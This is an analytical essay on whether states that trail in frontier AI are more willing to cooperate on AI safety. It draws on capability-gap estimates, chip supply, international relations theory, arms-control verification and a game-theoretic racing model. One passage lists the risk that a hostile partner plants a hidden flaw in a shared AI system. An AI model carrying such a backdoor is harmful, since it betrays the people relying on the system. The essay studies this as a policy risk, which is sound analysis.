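# Does Trailing in AI Capability Make a State More Willing to Cooperate on AI Safety?

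## Who trails whom, and what counts as cooperation

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. American companies build most of them, Chinese companies are some months behind, and most other countries use American or Chinese systems. As the systems have grown more powerful, researchers, officials and some developers have called on governments to cooperate against the risks. Some want states to slow development or promise each other restraint, while others ask for smaller steps, such as testing models together. Countries that are behind might seem the most willing to agree.

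A state that is behind in AI has a reason to want restraint from others and a reason to avoid restraint itself. If only the leader stopped, the state could use the time to catch up, but if everyone stopped, it would stay behind for as long as the agreement lasted. Which reason is stronger depends on how far behind the state is, what the agreement would require of it, and whether its government thinks it could still win.

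### The leader and the followers

The leading state, currently the United States, is the one whose developers have the most capable systems. A close follower, such as China, trails the leader but is near enough to hope to catch up. Distant followers, including the United Kingdom, Russia and most members of the European Union, have no realistic prospect of leading soon.

The evidence for the American lead is fairly consistent. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of that index came from the United States. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the American company Anthropic, had set the latest record with a score of 174.

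Europe's best-known developer, the French company Mistral AI, is well short of this. Its Mistral Medium 3 scored about 135 on the index in May 2025. OpenAI's o3, released a month earlier, scored about 147, and Alibaba's Qwen3, a Chinese model released the same spring, scored about 139. Europe also produces fewer notable models. Stanford University's AI Index report counted 3 from Europe in 2024, compared with 40 from the United States and 15 from China, according to Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*.

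Britain is harder to classify. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and Epoch AI lists the company's models under both the United Kingdom and the United States. But its owner is American, so a British government could not count on those models as its own. There is little evidence about Russia's position because public comparisons of frontier models seldom include a Russian one. That absence is a rough sign that Russia trails the frontier, but it doesn't show by how much.

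Rankings of individual models change quickly. In July 2026, Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, was third in the world on an index kept by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that it had fallen to ninth by September because American companies had released newer models. A government would have judged its position differently in July than in September.

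### How many months behind China is

The capability gap is the distance between one state's best AI systems and another's, and researchers usually state it in months. The standard figure, from Epoch AI, is that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen months.

Epoch AI calculates the gap for each date. It takes the score of the best Chinese model available on that date and finds the last day on which the best American model was no better, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap is the time between the two dates. It reached its fourteen-month maximum in May 2024, when a Chinese model passed the score of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. At the end of 2025, no Chinese model had yet passed o3, released in April of that year, so the gap was roughly eight months.

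Two features of this method affect what political conclusions it can support. First, a single reading depends heavily on when models are released, because the gap grows by a day every day until a Chinese developer releases something better, and then drops at once. Second, the method measures how long ago the United States had the capability China has now, and China might need more or less time than that to reach the present American level. *How far behind are open models?* raises a related difficulty using OpenAI's o1-preview and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which matched it on one threshold 4.3 months later. It is unclear whether that is the gap at the time of the first release or of the second.

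Later estimates mostly compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones. Researchers use this as a substitute for comparing China with the United States because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, while the leading American models are closed. Epoch AI found that open models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, or 8 points on its index. This figure only approximates China's lag, since some open models come from other countries.

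Other evaluators have found similar gaps using different methods. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested how well models carry out cyberattacks and found open models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten in 2025. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, applied Epoch AI's method to the same field and found GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, six to seven months behind closed models. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, the American standards agency NIST judged in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in overall capability.

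By the autumn, observers disagreed about whether the gap was widening or narrowing. In September the software organisation Mozilla put open models three to six months behind the frontier. In November Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggested that the gap could grow to nine months, because Washington had made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad and American companies had made their models harder to copy. The nine-month figure is a projection rather than a measurement. All the recent estimates lie between three and nine months, and any gap in that range makes China a close follower.

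Estimates of the gap are much less stable in percentages than in months. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported in October that Bloomberg Intelligence, a research arm of the news company, put the US lead at only 3 per cent, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That estimate was based on LiveBench, a set of questions and tasks on which DeepSeek's best model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. Yet on the Artificial Analysis index in November, the best Chinese model scored 47, about 28 per cent below the best American model's 65. New models had come out in between, and Artificial Analysis had changed its method, but most of the difference probably comes from the tests themselves. When the best models already answer most questions correctly, their scores bunch together, and a harder test separates them.

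### Chips and military use

China is much further behind in chips than in models. By Bogaart and colleagues' count, 72 per cent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 per cent is in China. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT performs 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, depending on the work. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, points out that power is of little use for AI without advanced chips and memory.

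Chinese developers have kept their models closer to American ones than their supply of chips would suggest, partly by using computation efficiently. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used more than thirty times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max, though it labels these estimates speculative. The two models were about two points apart on the index. Some Chinese companies have rented chips in other Asian countries. American security agencies also accuse Chinese companies of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Several of the companies deny the accusation. Renting and distillation both depend on access that the leading state can restrict, so a follower in this situation may be only half a year behind and still lack the means to take the lead.

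No public index measures military use of AI, and armed forces keep their test results secret. Their ability to use AI depends on sensors, training, weapons production and commanders' willingness to rely on the software. Many of the systems on a drone are small enough to run on a cheap chip, and an army can download a six-month-old open-weight model and find it sufficient. A state's position in military AI can therefore differ widely from its position in frontier development. Russia, for example, has no frontier developer but has years of wartime experience with drones. Such a state would lose almost nothing from a limit on frontier AI but might lose a good deal from a limit on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. Its willingness to accept a limit on frontier AI is thus a poor guide to whether it would accept one on autonomous weapons.

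### Three forms of cooperation and three acts

Cooperation on AI safety covers measures that require very different things of a state. A slowdown limits how fast frontier AI is developed, whether by agreement or by one state alone, and a full pause is the extreme case. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, studies a typical design, a ceiling on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Finke notes that even a low ceiling would not stop progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models trained under it.

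A reciprocal commitment is a promise of restraint that holds only while the other side keeps its own. The restraint can be a slowdown in development or something much narrower, such as keeping AI out of a certain kind of weapon. A safety initiative is a measure against AI risk that does not limit development, such as shared testing, a duty to notify others of incidents, or a summit. A close follower has the most to lose from a slowdown, since it may lose the chance to catch up. A distant follower gives up almost nothing by supporting a slowdown, and may even gain from a safety initiative that gives its experts access to the leader's models.

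A state can also propose any such measure, accept it when another state proposes it, and comply with it after signing. Trailing need not affect all three in the same way. A trailing state may have good reason to propose a slowdown that would hold the leader back, but the same reason may tempt it to cheat once the leader has stopped. Compliance is the hardest of the three to secure. Finke assumes that the parties could not switch off each other's data centres, and concludes that their main reason to comply would then be to protect their reputations.

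Proposals are the easiest of the three to observe, but they are weak evidence of willingness. A government that expects a refusal risks very little by making an offer, because it gives up no development and the refusal makes its rival look reckless. A distant follower also risks little when it proposes limits on an activity it does not engage in. The leader can make offers that sacrifice little too, such as a freeze at present levels that would preserve its lead. An offer is stronger evidence when the proposer gives up or risks something, as when a state halts one of its own projects first, opens its data centres to inspectors, or repeats the offer after the rival has shown signs of accepting it.

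### Why a deal can fail when both sides want one

The simplest model of the problem is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, so both refuse and end up with an outcome they like less than mutual cooperation. In the table, each state either restrains its AI development or races. The first number is the leader's ranking of the outcome and the second is the follower's, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

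| | Follower restrains | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Leader races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The leader does better by racing whether the follower restrains itself (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 1). The same is true for the follower, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both restrained themselves.

The table treats the two states as equals, unlike the puzzle at the start. For a follower, joint restraint means remaining second. A close follower that is confident of catching up may prefer an open race to a freeze, which would swap its 2 and its 3 in the table. The game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and the follower would not sign an agreement even if inspections were perfect. If the follower expects to lose the race, or fears that racing will end in disaster for everyone, the original numbers still apply and an agreement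 is worth having.

Relative gains are what a state gains from a deal compared with what its rival gains. A government that cares about them may refuse an agreement that makes both countries safer if its rival would gain more. For example, an agreement could cap training computation at a level that Chinese companies lack the chips to reach but American companies already exceed. The cap would constrain only the leader, so the United States would have to weigh the added safety against a shrinking lead.

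A commitment problem arises when a deal fails because one side will later have both the power and a reason to break it. China might sign a slowdown while it is short of chips, build up its own chip industry, and leave once it could win. An American government that foresaw this would refuse at the outset, even if the Chinese offer were sincere when made. A leader can create the same problem if it promises to share the benefits of advanced AI with a follower that stops, because nothing compels it to keep the promise once its lead is decisive. Treaties usually allow withdrawal after a notice period, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Finke recommends four months, about as long as the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct, so that the parties could still respond if an outsider suddenly acquired enough chips to match them.

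Verification lets each party check that the others are complying. It addresses the fear of being cheated, which drives the prisoner's dilemma, but it requires states to give up some secrecy and sovereignty. States accepted international inspections of their nuclear facilities under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Finke attributes this to a strong belief that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. A follower that takes AI risk less seriously than those states took nuclear war would have less reason to let inspectors in.

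### Measured and perceived position

Governments act on where they think they stand, which can differ from what the tests show. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that by June 2026 Stanford's AI Index suggested China had largely erased the American advantage in quality, while David Sacks, until recently the White House's AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months. About a year earlier, he had put it at three to six months. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state-owned newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 per cent, the figure most flattering to China of those in circulation.

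Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the institute GovAI, argues that such perceptions matter more in Washington than benchmarks do. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. In Qian's account, Americans combine China's engineers, electricity and data into one general sense that China is catching up, although none of these would let it overtake the United States during a slowdown. If Qian is right, a wider measured lead would not by itself make the leading state more willing to pause.

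The evidence for this is an interpretation of public debate and some conversations, not a record of how officials made particular decisions, and Sacks's June estimate was close to what the evaluators had measured. The argument is more convincing about how large a lead Americans would consider safe, which no benchmark can settle. The government of a trailing state has to make a similar judgement. China's leaders, for example, could see a seven-month lag as a reason to press on or as a sign that the race is lost, and they would take opposite views of a slowdown depending on which they believed.

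## What international relations theory predicts

A government's view of a slowdown depends on what it expects other states to do with their power. International relations theory studies how states behave when no authority stands above them. Its realist school holds that states fear each other and therefore guard their position, while its institutionalist school holds that rules and organisations can make states' promises reliable. The two schools support four predictions about leading and trailing states, which partly contradict each other. Most of this work is older than frontier AI, so applying it requires an assumption about how much a lead in AI is worth.

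### Weaker states want rules that bind the strong

Ikenberry's *After Victory* argues that the order that emerges after a major war depends on whether powerful countries can make commitments and restrain their power. Weaker states that fear the winner will exploit them have reason to resist it or keep their distance. If the winner accepts rules that limit its power, they have less to fear and more reason to cooperate. The winner gives up some freedom and gets cooperation that it would otherwise have to compel. Roland (2003), reviewing the book, describes the American settlement after 1945 as a trade of power for cooperation, in which other Western states wanted to bind the United States to their security.

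Trailing states should therefore favour binding rules on frontier AI, since they have few other ways to constrain the leader. This applies most to states far behind, which would give up almost nothing. The theory applies more to whether trailing states accept and comply with rules than to whether they propose them, because in Ikenberry's account the strong state proposes them.

It also fits allies better than rivals. Roland notes that the United States built two orders after 1945. The Western order rested on shared rules, while the order aimed at the communist bloc relied on economic, political and military pressure. Britain and most members of the European Union resemble the states in the Western order, but China does not.

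In *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, Schweller praises Ikenberry's book but doubts that binding institutions, such as NATO and the World Trade Organization, can restrain a powerful state as Ikenberry claims. Realists usually doubt this because a state strong enough to write the rules is strong enough to break them. The objection is serious for AI, where the leader's advantage might grow after it signs an agreement. Weaker states might still sign, because a rule that discourages abuse a little is better than none, but they would have little reason to give up much for it.

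### A close follower refuses a freeze

A freeze on AI capability would keep a close follower in second place. Power-transition theory, a branch of realism, holds that rising states want to shift the distribution of power in their favour, and a freeze would stop them just as they were succeeding. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, finds it hard to see why a government would sign a deal that favours its rival.

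Realists and institutionalists disagreed for years about how far such worries prevent cooperation. Joseph Grieco, a realist, argued in 1988 that states care about relative gains as well as their own. He wrote the value of a deal to a state as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k measures how much the state minds falling behind. Suppose a deal would give a follower 2 and the leader 4, and that no deal is worth 0. A follower with a k of 0.5 values the deal at 1 and signs. With a k of 1.5 it values the same deal at −1 and refuses, although it would have gained.

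Robert Powell objected in 1991 that building a concern for relative gains into a state's preferences doesn't explain where the concern comes from. In his model, states care only about their own wealth, but a state that gains more today can use the difference to attack its partner later. The states can cooperate if war costs so much that the larger gain poses no threat, but not if the cost is low enough to make war a real option.

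By this reasoning, nuclear weapons should make it possible for the United States and China to agree on AI, because they make war ruinous whichever side has the better models. That would change if AI could disable a nuclear arsenal, since a small lead might then be decisive.

Duncan Snidal, also writing in 1991, showed that concern about relative gains weakens as the number of states grows. If two of four equal states sign a deal that gives one a gain of 2 and the other a gain of 3, the state that gains 2 falls one behind its partner but moves two ahead of each outsider. If it refuses, its partner can sign with another state, and the state that refused falls behind both.

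Snidal's argument applies well to distant followers. If Britain turned down access to American models because the United States would gain more, the only result might be that Britain fell behind France. The argument applies less well to the United States and China, because no third state is close enough to the frontier for a gain over it to make up for a loss to the other.

A trailing state that turns down a freeze may be holding out for a better one, so its refusal does not prove that it fears its rival's gains. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* describes a trade-off, first identified by the strategist Thomas Schelling, between the shared benefits of cooperation and each party's wish for the best terms.

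The prediction's main weakness is that it assumes the trailing state expects to narrow the gap. If China's leaders thought their shortage of chips would widen their lag from months to years, a freeze would protect their position.

### Trailing states want access more than limits

Most trailing states have no frontier AI systems for a limit to restrict, but they would gain from access to them. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, describe a dilemma that arises when a technology has both military and civilian uses. States want to curb a costly military competition, but they don't want to limit valuable civilian uses. A country that imports its AI has mainly civilian interests at stake, so it would be expected to propose shared research, computing power and testing more often than limits.

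States that lead in a technology have sometimes shared it with rivals when it suited them. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised detonation of a nuclear weapon. The United States shared basic designs with the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. Both countries gained from a lower risk of accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

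AI safety research is harder to separate from the technology it protects. Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks in cooperating on it: the work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other sensitive information, or let a hostile partner plant a hidden flaw in a shared system. The second risk mainly concerns the state that is ahead. For example, evaluators test how dangerous a model could be by looking for techniques that draw out its best performance, and a rival could use the same techniques to improve its own models. One such technique, telling models to think step by step, greatly improved their results on many tasks.

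Bucknall and colleagues judge cooperation easier in two areas, verification research and shared protocols, than in the rest. Much verification research concerns confirming claims a developer has already made, so it need not reveal new abilities. Shared protocols, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all parties already know. Joint testing and shared computing infrastructure are riskier, though the paper does not advise against them. These are expert judgements, not measurements. If they are right, a leading state will offer trailing states common procedures more readily than access to its models or computing power.

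A trailing state may complicate this prediction by asking for technology in exchange for accepting limits. Its request would then be little evidence of which it values more. Its preferences may also change with the danger it perceives. A government that feared losing control of AI, or being at the mercy of whoever controlled it, might want limits even if they brought no technology.

### Leaders propose limits to preserve an advantage

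Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control, each based on a different theory of why wars happen. People who blame arms industries and militarist groups seek disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward striking first seek stability, by limiting such weapons and allowing defensive ones. Those who blame aggressive states seek advantage, by keeping dangerous countries weaker than peaceful ones.

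A leading state can seek advantage by imposing stricter limits on its rival than on itself, or by proposing equal limits on a type of weapon in which the rival is stronger. Maurer thinks this can be more than a cynical ploy, because a lead held by the more peaceful state might deter war. In 1969 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that an agreement with Moscow could freeze the strategic relationship and preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best".

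An agreement would need the weaker side's signature, and Maurer collects several reasons why that side might sign. It could be tricked, or its leader might need a diplomatic success at home. The agreement could also give each side a different advantage, as when Japan accepted a smaller fleet in 1922 and the United States agreed not to fortify its bases in the western Pacific. The two governments might also disagree about the future, so that each expects the agreement to work in its favour. A Chinese government confident in its chip industry and an American government confident in its laboratories could therefore accept the same short pause.

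However, a leader may not need an agreement to keep its lead. The United States, for example, can restrict exports of advanced chips without limiting its own developers. A government that expects its lead to grow has even less reason to propose a mutual limit. The prediction therefore fits a leader that expects to lose its advantage and has no easier way to keep it. Maurer also reports the more general criticism that arms control negotiations merely ratify the existing balance.

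### Inspection and military secrets

A state might want an agreement and still be unable to accept the inspections that would make it work. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this is the main reason states seldom limit their arms, because inspectors see more than whether a state is complying. In their view, fear of cheating is not a sufficient explanation, since a state can usually prove its compliance by letting inspectors in.

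In their model, one state may arm in secret and the other watches for signs of it. A deal can last only if the potential cheat would lose at least as much by cheating as it could hope to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded, and k is what the effort costs. G is how much better off a side that cheats would be with the new weapons than if it were caught and punished. S is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding conflict, which can be used to reward compliance. δ is the weight they give to the next period. The left side of the condition is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain. Better monitoring raises τ, which makes the condition easier to meet.

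Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is that inspections not reveal so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack, or to build up its own arms, than to keep the deal. An agreement that depends on inspection is possible only if some level of openness meets both requirements. If inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm.

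"Why Arms Control Is So Rare" tests its argument on Iraq after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Together, these cases account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries. States could limit battleships in the 1920s because spies could count them in the shipyards. Limits on aircraft and armies would have required inspectors, and the powers never agreed to such limits.

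Coe and Vaynman's cases suggest that weaker and stronger states fear different losses from inspections, though they do not say which side bears more of this burden. Weaker states fear that inspectors will find their weaknesses. In the early 1930s, Britain's Admiralty did not want others to learn how low its stocks of war material had fallen. In Iraq, the office that concealed the weapons programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, so inspecting it would have helped the Americans who were trying to overthrow him. Stronger states worry more about losing their technology. In the 1980s, the United States proposed anytime, anywhere inspections of Soviet missile sites, then concluded that it could not accept the same terms itself, partly because it wanted to protect its stealth technology and industrial methods.

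How hard inspection is for a state depends on its political system as well as its strength. Coe and Vaynman expect it to be harder for closed states and for states whose armed forces run the relevant sites. That would make it harder for China than for the United States, where private companies own the data centres. However, American companies keep their best models secret, while most leading Chinese models are free to download, so an inspector might find more worth copying in an American data centre. If the trailing state fears attack, it probably has more to lose from inspection, since exposing a weakness to a stronger enemy is worse than losing part of a lead. If neither side expects war, the leading state probably has more to lose.

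Relative strength may also matter less than timing. According to New Books Network's summary of Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), political uncertainty inside a country, such as a change of leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible. A state that trails in AI might then change its mind about an agreement even if the capability gap stays the same.

### Whether a follower can trust the leader

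Inspection can show what the leader is doing now, but a follower also needs to know what the leader would do if it won. Patell and Guest (2026) examine this commitment problem in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not threaten their survival even if AI gave it a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. They doubt that such an advantage is technically possible, but a rival that thought it was possible might still attack first to prevent it.

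Such a promise has two weaknesses. A penalty that would deter the United States today might not deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. American intentions could also change, because new people take office and power may change those who hold it, so even a rival that fully trusted the present government would have reason to worry.

Spending money to prove good faith does not solve the problem, because an aggressive government would spend it too. Avoiding a war until it had its advantage would be worth even more to it than to a peaceful government. In the paper's simplest model, a promise holds only if the penalty for breaking it is at least as large as what an aggressive government would gain from domination. Public embarrassment is unlikely to be a large enough penalty, so Patell and Guest consider stronger measures, such as keeping many American AI chips in another country,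 which could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its word. They add that Washington would be very unlikely to accept this today.

The problem is easier to solve if a government doubts whether a decisive advantage is possible, or thinks it would be temporary, because that government needs much less reassurance to refrain from war. However, Patell and Guest address restraint in using AI and deliberately leave out limits on building it.

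Their argument still counts against the prediction that close followers refuse a freeze. If the leader cannot credibly promise to use a decisive advantage gently, a follower that expects to lose the race has a reason to stop the leader from getting one. But the follower would also have to believe that the leader would honor the freeze, and a country with many more chips could gain a great deal by breaking it. A frightened follower should therefore care more about inspection and limits on chips than about a declaration.

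### Whether a closer race favours a truce

Theorists also disagree about whether a narrower gap should make rivals more cooperative. Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* that it should. They imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish might sensibly race an opponent who starts at the beginning, but two runners who both start at the beginning would do better to call the race off. Likewise, the United States and China should be less willing to race when either could lose.

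They also consider races in which each additional step ahead is worth more than the one before, as might happen if AI speeds up its own development. They conclude that a state gains least from extra effort when it is level with its rival. This conclusion is less convincing than the one about the footrace. If a small lead grows by itself, the first step is valuable because it makes the later ones possible, and two level rivals would have good reason to compete for it.

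Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, draw the opposite conclusion about American policy. They claim that China favours limits because it is behind in both models and chips and because it intends to cheat. In their view, American companies would obey a treaty because American courts would enforce it, while the Chinese Communist Party would let its own developers ignore it. They argue that the United States should instead keep advanced chips and the tools for making them away from China.

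Dodge and Hochberg also argue that nobody could verify an AI treaty, because the same model can draft a legal brief, write a fraudulent email and help design a protein without any change that an inspector could count. This is a good objection to counting AI systems like missiles, but a weaker one to a ceiling on computing power, since inspectors can look for large data centres. They say that Claude largely wrote the section of their article that contains this argument.

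The two articles agree that China has reason to negotiate but disagree about what would happen after it signed. Dodge and Hochberg expect a trailing state to propose limits eagerly and then break them. Goldstein and Salib's reasoning implies that a state that fears losing should want the agreement to last, and that both sides should be willing to pay for inspections. Because the two views differ on inspections, a trailing state's position on them is a better test of the views than a general call for cooperation.

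If China accepted intrusive inspections of its largest data centres, that would be strong evidence that it wanted more than to slow the Americans down. A refusal would be much weaker evidence that this was its only aim, because Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its weapons programmes. Goldstein and Salib also propose a joint American and Chinese laboratory at the frontier. Unlike a freeze, this would bring the follower level with the leader, so China might welcome it and still reject an agreement that kept it in second place.

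Dodge and Hochberg offer little evidence about Chinese intentions beyond China's trade record and comparisons with German and Soviet violations of earlier treaties. Goldstein and Salib rely on an analogy to a race in which both runners know the stakes and can stop at the same moment. Their case for a truce is stronger if both governments believe losing would be disastrous and can watch each other closely enough to stop together. A small gap in capability doesn't guarantee either condition, and it may encourage the trailing state to think it can win.

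### What would count against each prediction

The predictions concern different acts, so a state can confirm one and contradict another in the same negotiation.

| Prediction | Acts it mainly concerns | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker states want rules that bind the strong | Accepting and complying | Distant followers reject binding limits on the leader, or break them, even though the limits cost them little |
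| A close follower refuses a freeze | Accepting | China accepts a verified freeze while it is behind and still expects to catch up |
| Trailing states want access more than limits | Proposing and accepting | Trailing states press for limits that bring them no technology, or give up an offer of access to get stricter limits |
| Leaders propose limits to preserve an advantage | Proposing | The leader proposes limits that would let others catch up, or rejects limits that would protect a lead it expects to lose |

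## Formal models of racing: when the trailing state takes more risk

Without an agreement, a trailing state has to decide alone how much risk to take. It can deploy a technology it does not fully understand, or wait until the technology is safer and accept that the leader may win in the meantime. Game theorists have modelled this choice by specifying each state's options and how much it values each outcome, then working out what both states would choose. Their results matter for cooperation because a slowdown requires a state to wait. A state that would wait anyway gives up little by agreeing to a slowdown, but one that would rather deploy early has a reason to break the agreement.

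### A race in which each state can deploy or wait

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model two states competing to be first to use a new technology, such as a cyberweapon or a swarm of autonomous drones. The winner gains a strategic advantage, but either state may cause a disaster that harms both, such as an accidental nuclear war.

Each state has a level of technical knowledge from 1 to 3 and can see the other's level. At level 1, a state can build only a basic version of the technology. At level 2, it can build a basic or an advanced version. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it with no chance of disaster or failure. At the end of each period, a state below level 3 has a fixed chance of moving up a level, so a trailing state may catch up just by waiting.

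In every period, both states decide at the same moment whether to deploy and which version to use. The state with the more capable version makes the first attempt, and the other gets a turn only if that attempt fails harmlessly. If their versions are equally capable, chance decides who goes first. The odds depend on how well a state understands what it deploys:

| Knowledge level | Version | Chance of disaster | Chance of harmless failure |
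|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic | δ0 | σ1 |
| 2 | Basic | δ1 | σ1 |
| 2 | Advanced | δ0 | σ2 |
| 3 | Any | 0 | 0 |

The remaining probability is the chance of winning. δ0 is larger than δ1, so a state runs more risk when it deploys the best version it can build than when it holds something back. σ1 is larger than σ2 because the basic version fails more often.

A state gets 0 if it wins, −e if it loses, and −1 if there is a disaster. The enmity e is how bad a state considers its rival's victory. It lies between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose than suffer the disaster. If neither ever deploys, each gets −q, where q is smaller than e, so both prefer a permanent stand-off to losing.

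For a real government, e would be a political judgement. If Chinese leaders expected to lose some export markets because of an American victory in AI, their e would be near 0. It might be near 1 if they expected that victory to end the Communist Party's rule.

### A last chance to win

A simplified example, which does not come from the paper, shows how enmity changes the decision. Suppose a trailing state is at level 1 and its rival will win in the next period unless the trailing state succeeds now. If it waits, it loses. If it deploys, it may cause a disaster, fail harmlessly and then lose, or win. The expected payoffs are:

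Deploying: −δ0 − σ1·e

Waiting: −e

Deploying is therefore better when e is greater than δ0/(1 − σ1).

If the chance of disaster is 0.15 and the chance of harmless failure is 0.5, the threshold for e is 0.3. A moderately hostile state with an e of 0.2 gets −0.25 from deploying and −0.2 from waiting, so it waits. A very hostile state with an e of 0.6 gets −0.45 from deploying and −0.6 from waiting, so it deploys. Both states face the same chance of disaster from deploying, but the very hostile state loses more if its rival wins.

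The trailing state's technology also matters. If the basic version failed harmlessly 80 per cent of the time, the threshold would rise to 0.75, and even the very hostile state would wait because the gamble would be too unlikely to succeed.

In the example so far, the rival can win safely. If the rival's own deployment had a 15 per cent chance of disaster, waiting would be worth −0.32 to the moderately hostile state and deploying −0.31. The state would then narrowly prefer to deploy, because waiting would no longer keep it out of danger. Stafford and colleagues describe the same motive in their model, where a state may deploy early partly to stop its rival from acting recklessly.

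*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents an extreme version of this reasoning. In its model of a race to artificial general intelligence, the shared disaster counts equally against waiting and deploying, so the choice depends mainly on the fear of being beaten. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, the disaster still affects the choice because a state that waits may learn to deploy more safely.

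### The capable and hostile follower

The full model has more periods than the example, but enmity and the quality of the basic technology still determine what the trailing state does. Stafford and colleagues combine the two in the product e(1 − σ1) and find two thresholds. When the product is very low, neither state deploys before it has mastered the technology, and there is no risk.

When the product is somewhat higher, the trailing state holds back while it is behind. If it catches up, both states deploy the basic version, which raises the shared risk. A state is in this situation if it is only moderately hostile, or if its technology is too poor to give it much chance of winning.

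Above the upper threshold, the trailing state cuts corners while it is behind. Once it catches up at level 2, it can deploy the basic version with a smaller chance of disaster, so it becomes more careful and the shared risk falls. Stafford and colleagues compare the trailing state to a runner who is behind near the end of a race but close enough to win by cheating. Runners who are tied have less reason to cheat, and those far behind give up.

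The leader may respond by taking more risk itself, to end the race before the follower causes a disaster. Both states would then be more dangerous, although only the follower is desperate.

These results hold under certain conditions, such as when deploying the best available version is neither very safe nor very dangerous. The model can also have several stable outcomes for the same parameter values. Stafford and colleagues report the one with the lowest risk, but real rivals might not coordinate on it.

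A distant follower resembles the state whose technology is too poor for a gamble, so its restraint is weak evidence of its attitude to AI safety. A close follower such as China probably has good enough technology for its enmity to affect how much risk it takes. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to take risks if they regarded an American victory as a disaster for China, but they could wait if they regarded it as a tolerable disappointment.

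*Safety Not Guaranteed* therefore supports Goldstein and Salib's view that a narrower gap favours restraint, but only for bitter rivals with capable technology. For milder rivals, a narrower gap can increase the danger. Stafford and colleagues note that other countries might reduce the danger by helping a frustrated follower catch up or helping the leader move out of reach. They caution against treating this as general advice because reducing enmity may work better, and in their model lower enmity never increases the risk.

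### How a safer technology can increase the total risk

People sometimes take more risks when an activity becomes safer, an effect known as risk compensation. Stafford and colleagues find that this effect can make safety improvements counterproductive.

In the paper's numerical example, e is 0.3, and one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Each state has a 25 per cent chance of moving up a level in each period. The basic version fails harmlessly half the time, and the advanced version does so 5 per cent of the time. A state at level 2 that deploys the basic version has a 5 per cent chance of causing a disaster. The paper then varies δ0, the chance of disaster when a state deploys the best version it can build.

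| δ0 | What the states do | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 17% | Both always deploy the best version they can build | About 17% when δ0 is 16% |
| About 17% to 20% | The follower waits and the leader deploys the basic version; if they draw level, both deploy the advanced version | About 9% when δ0 is 18% |
| Above about 20% | Both wait; if they draw level at level 2, both deploy the basic version | About 4% when δ0 is 22% |

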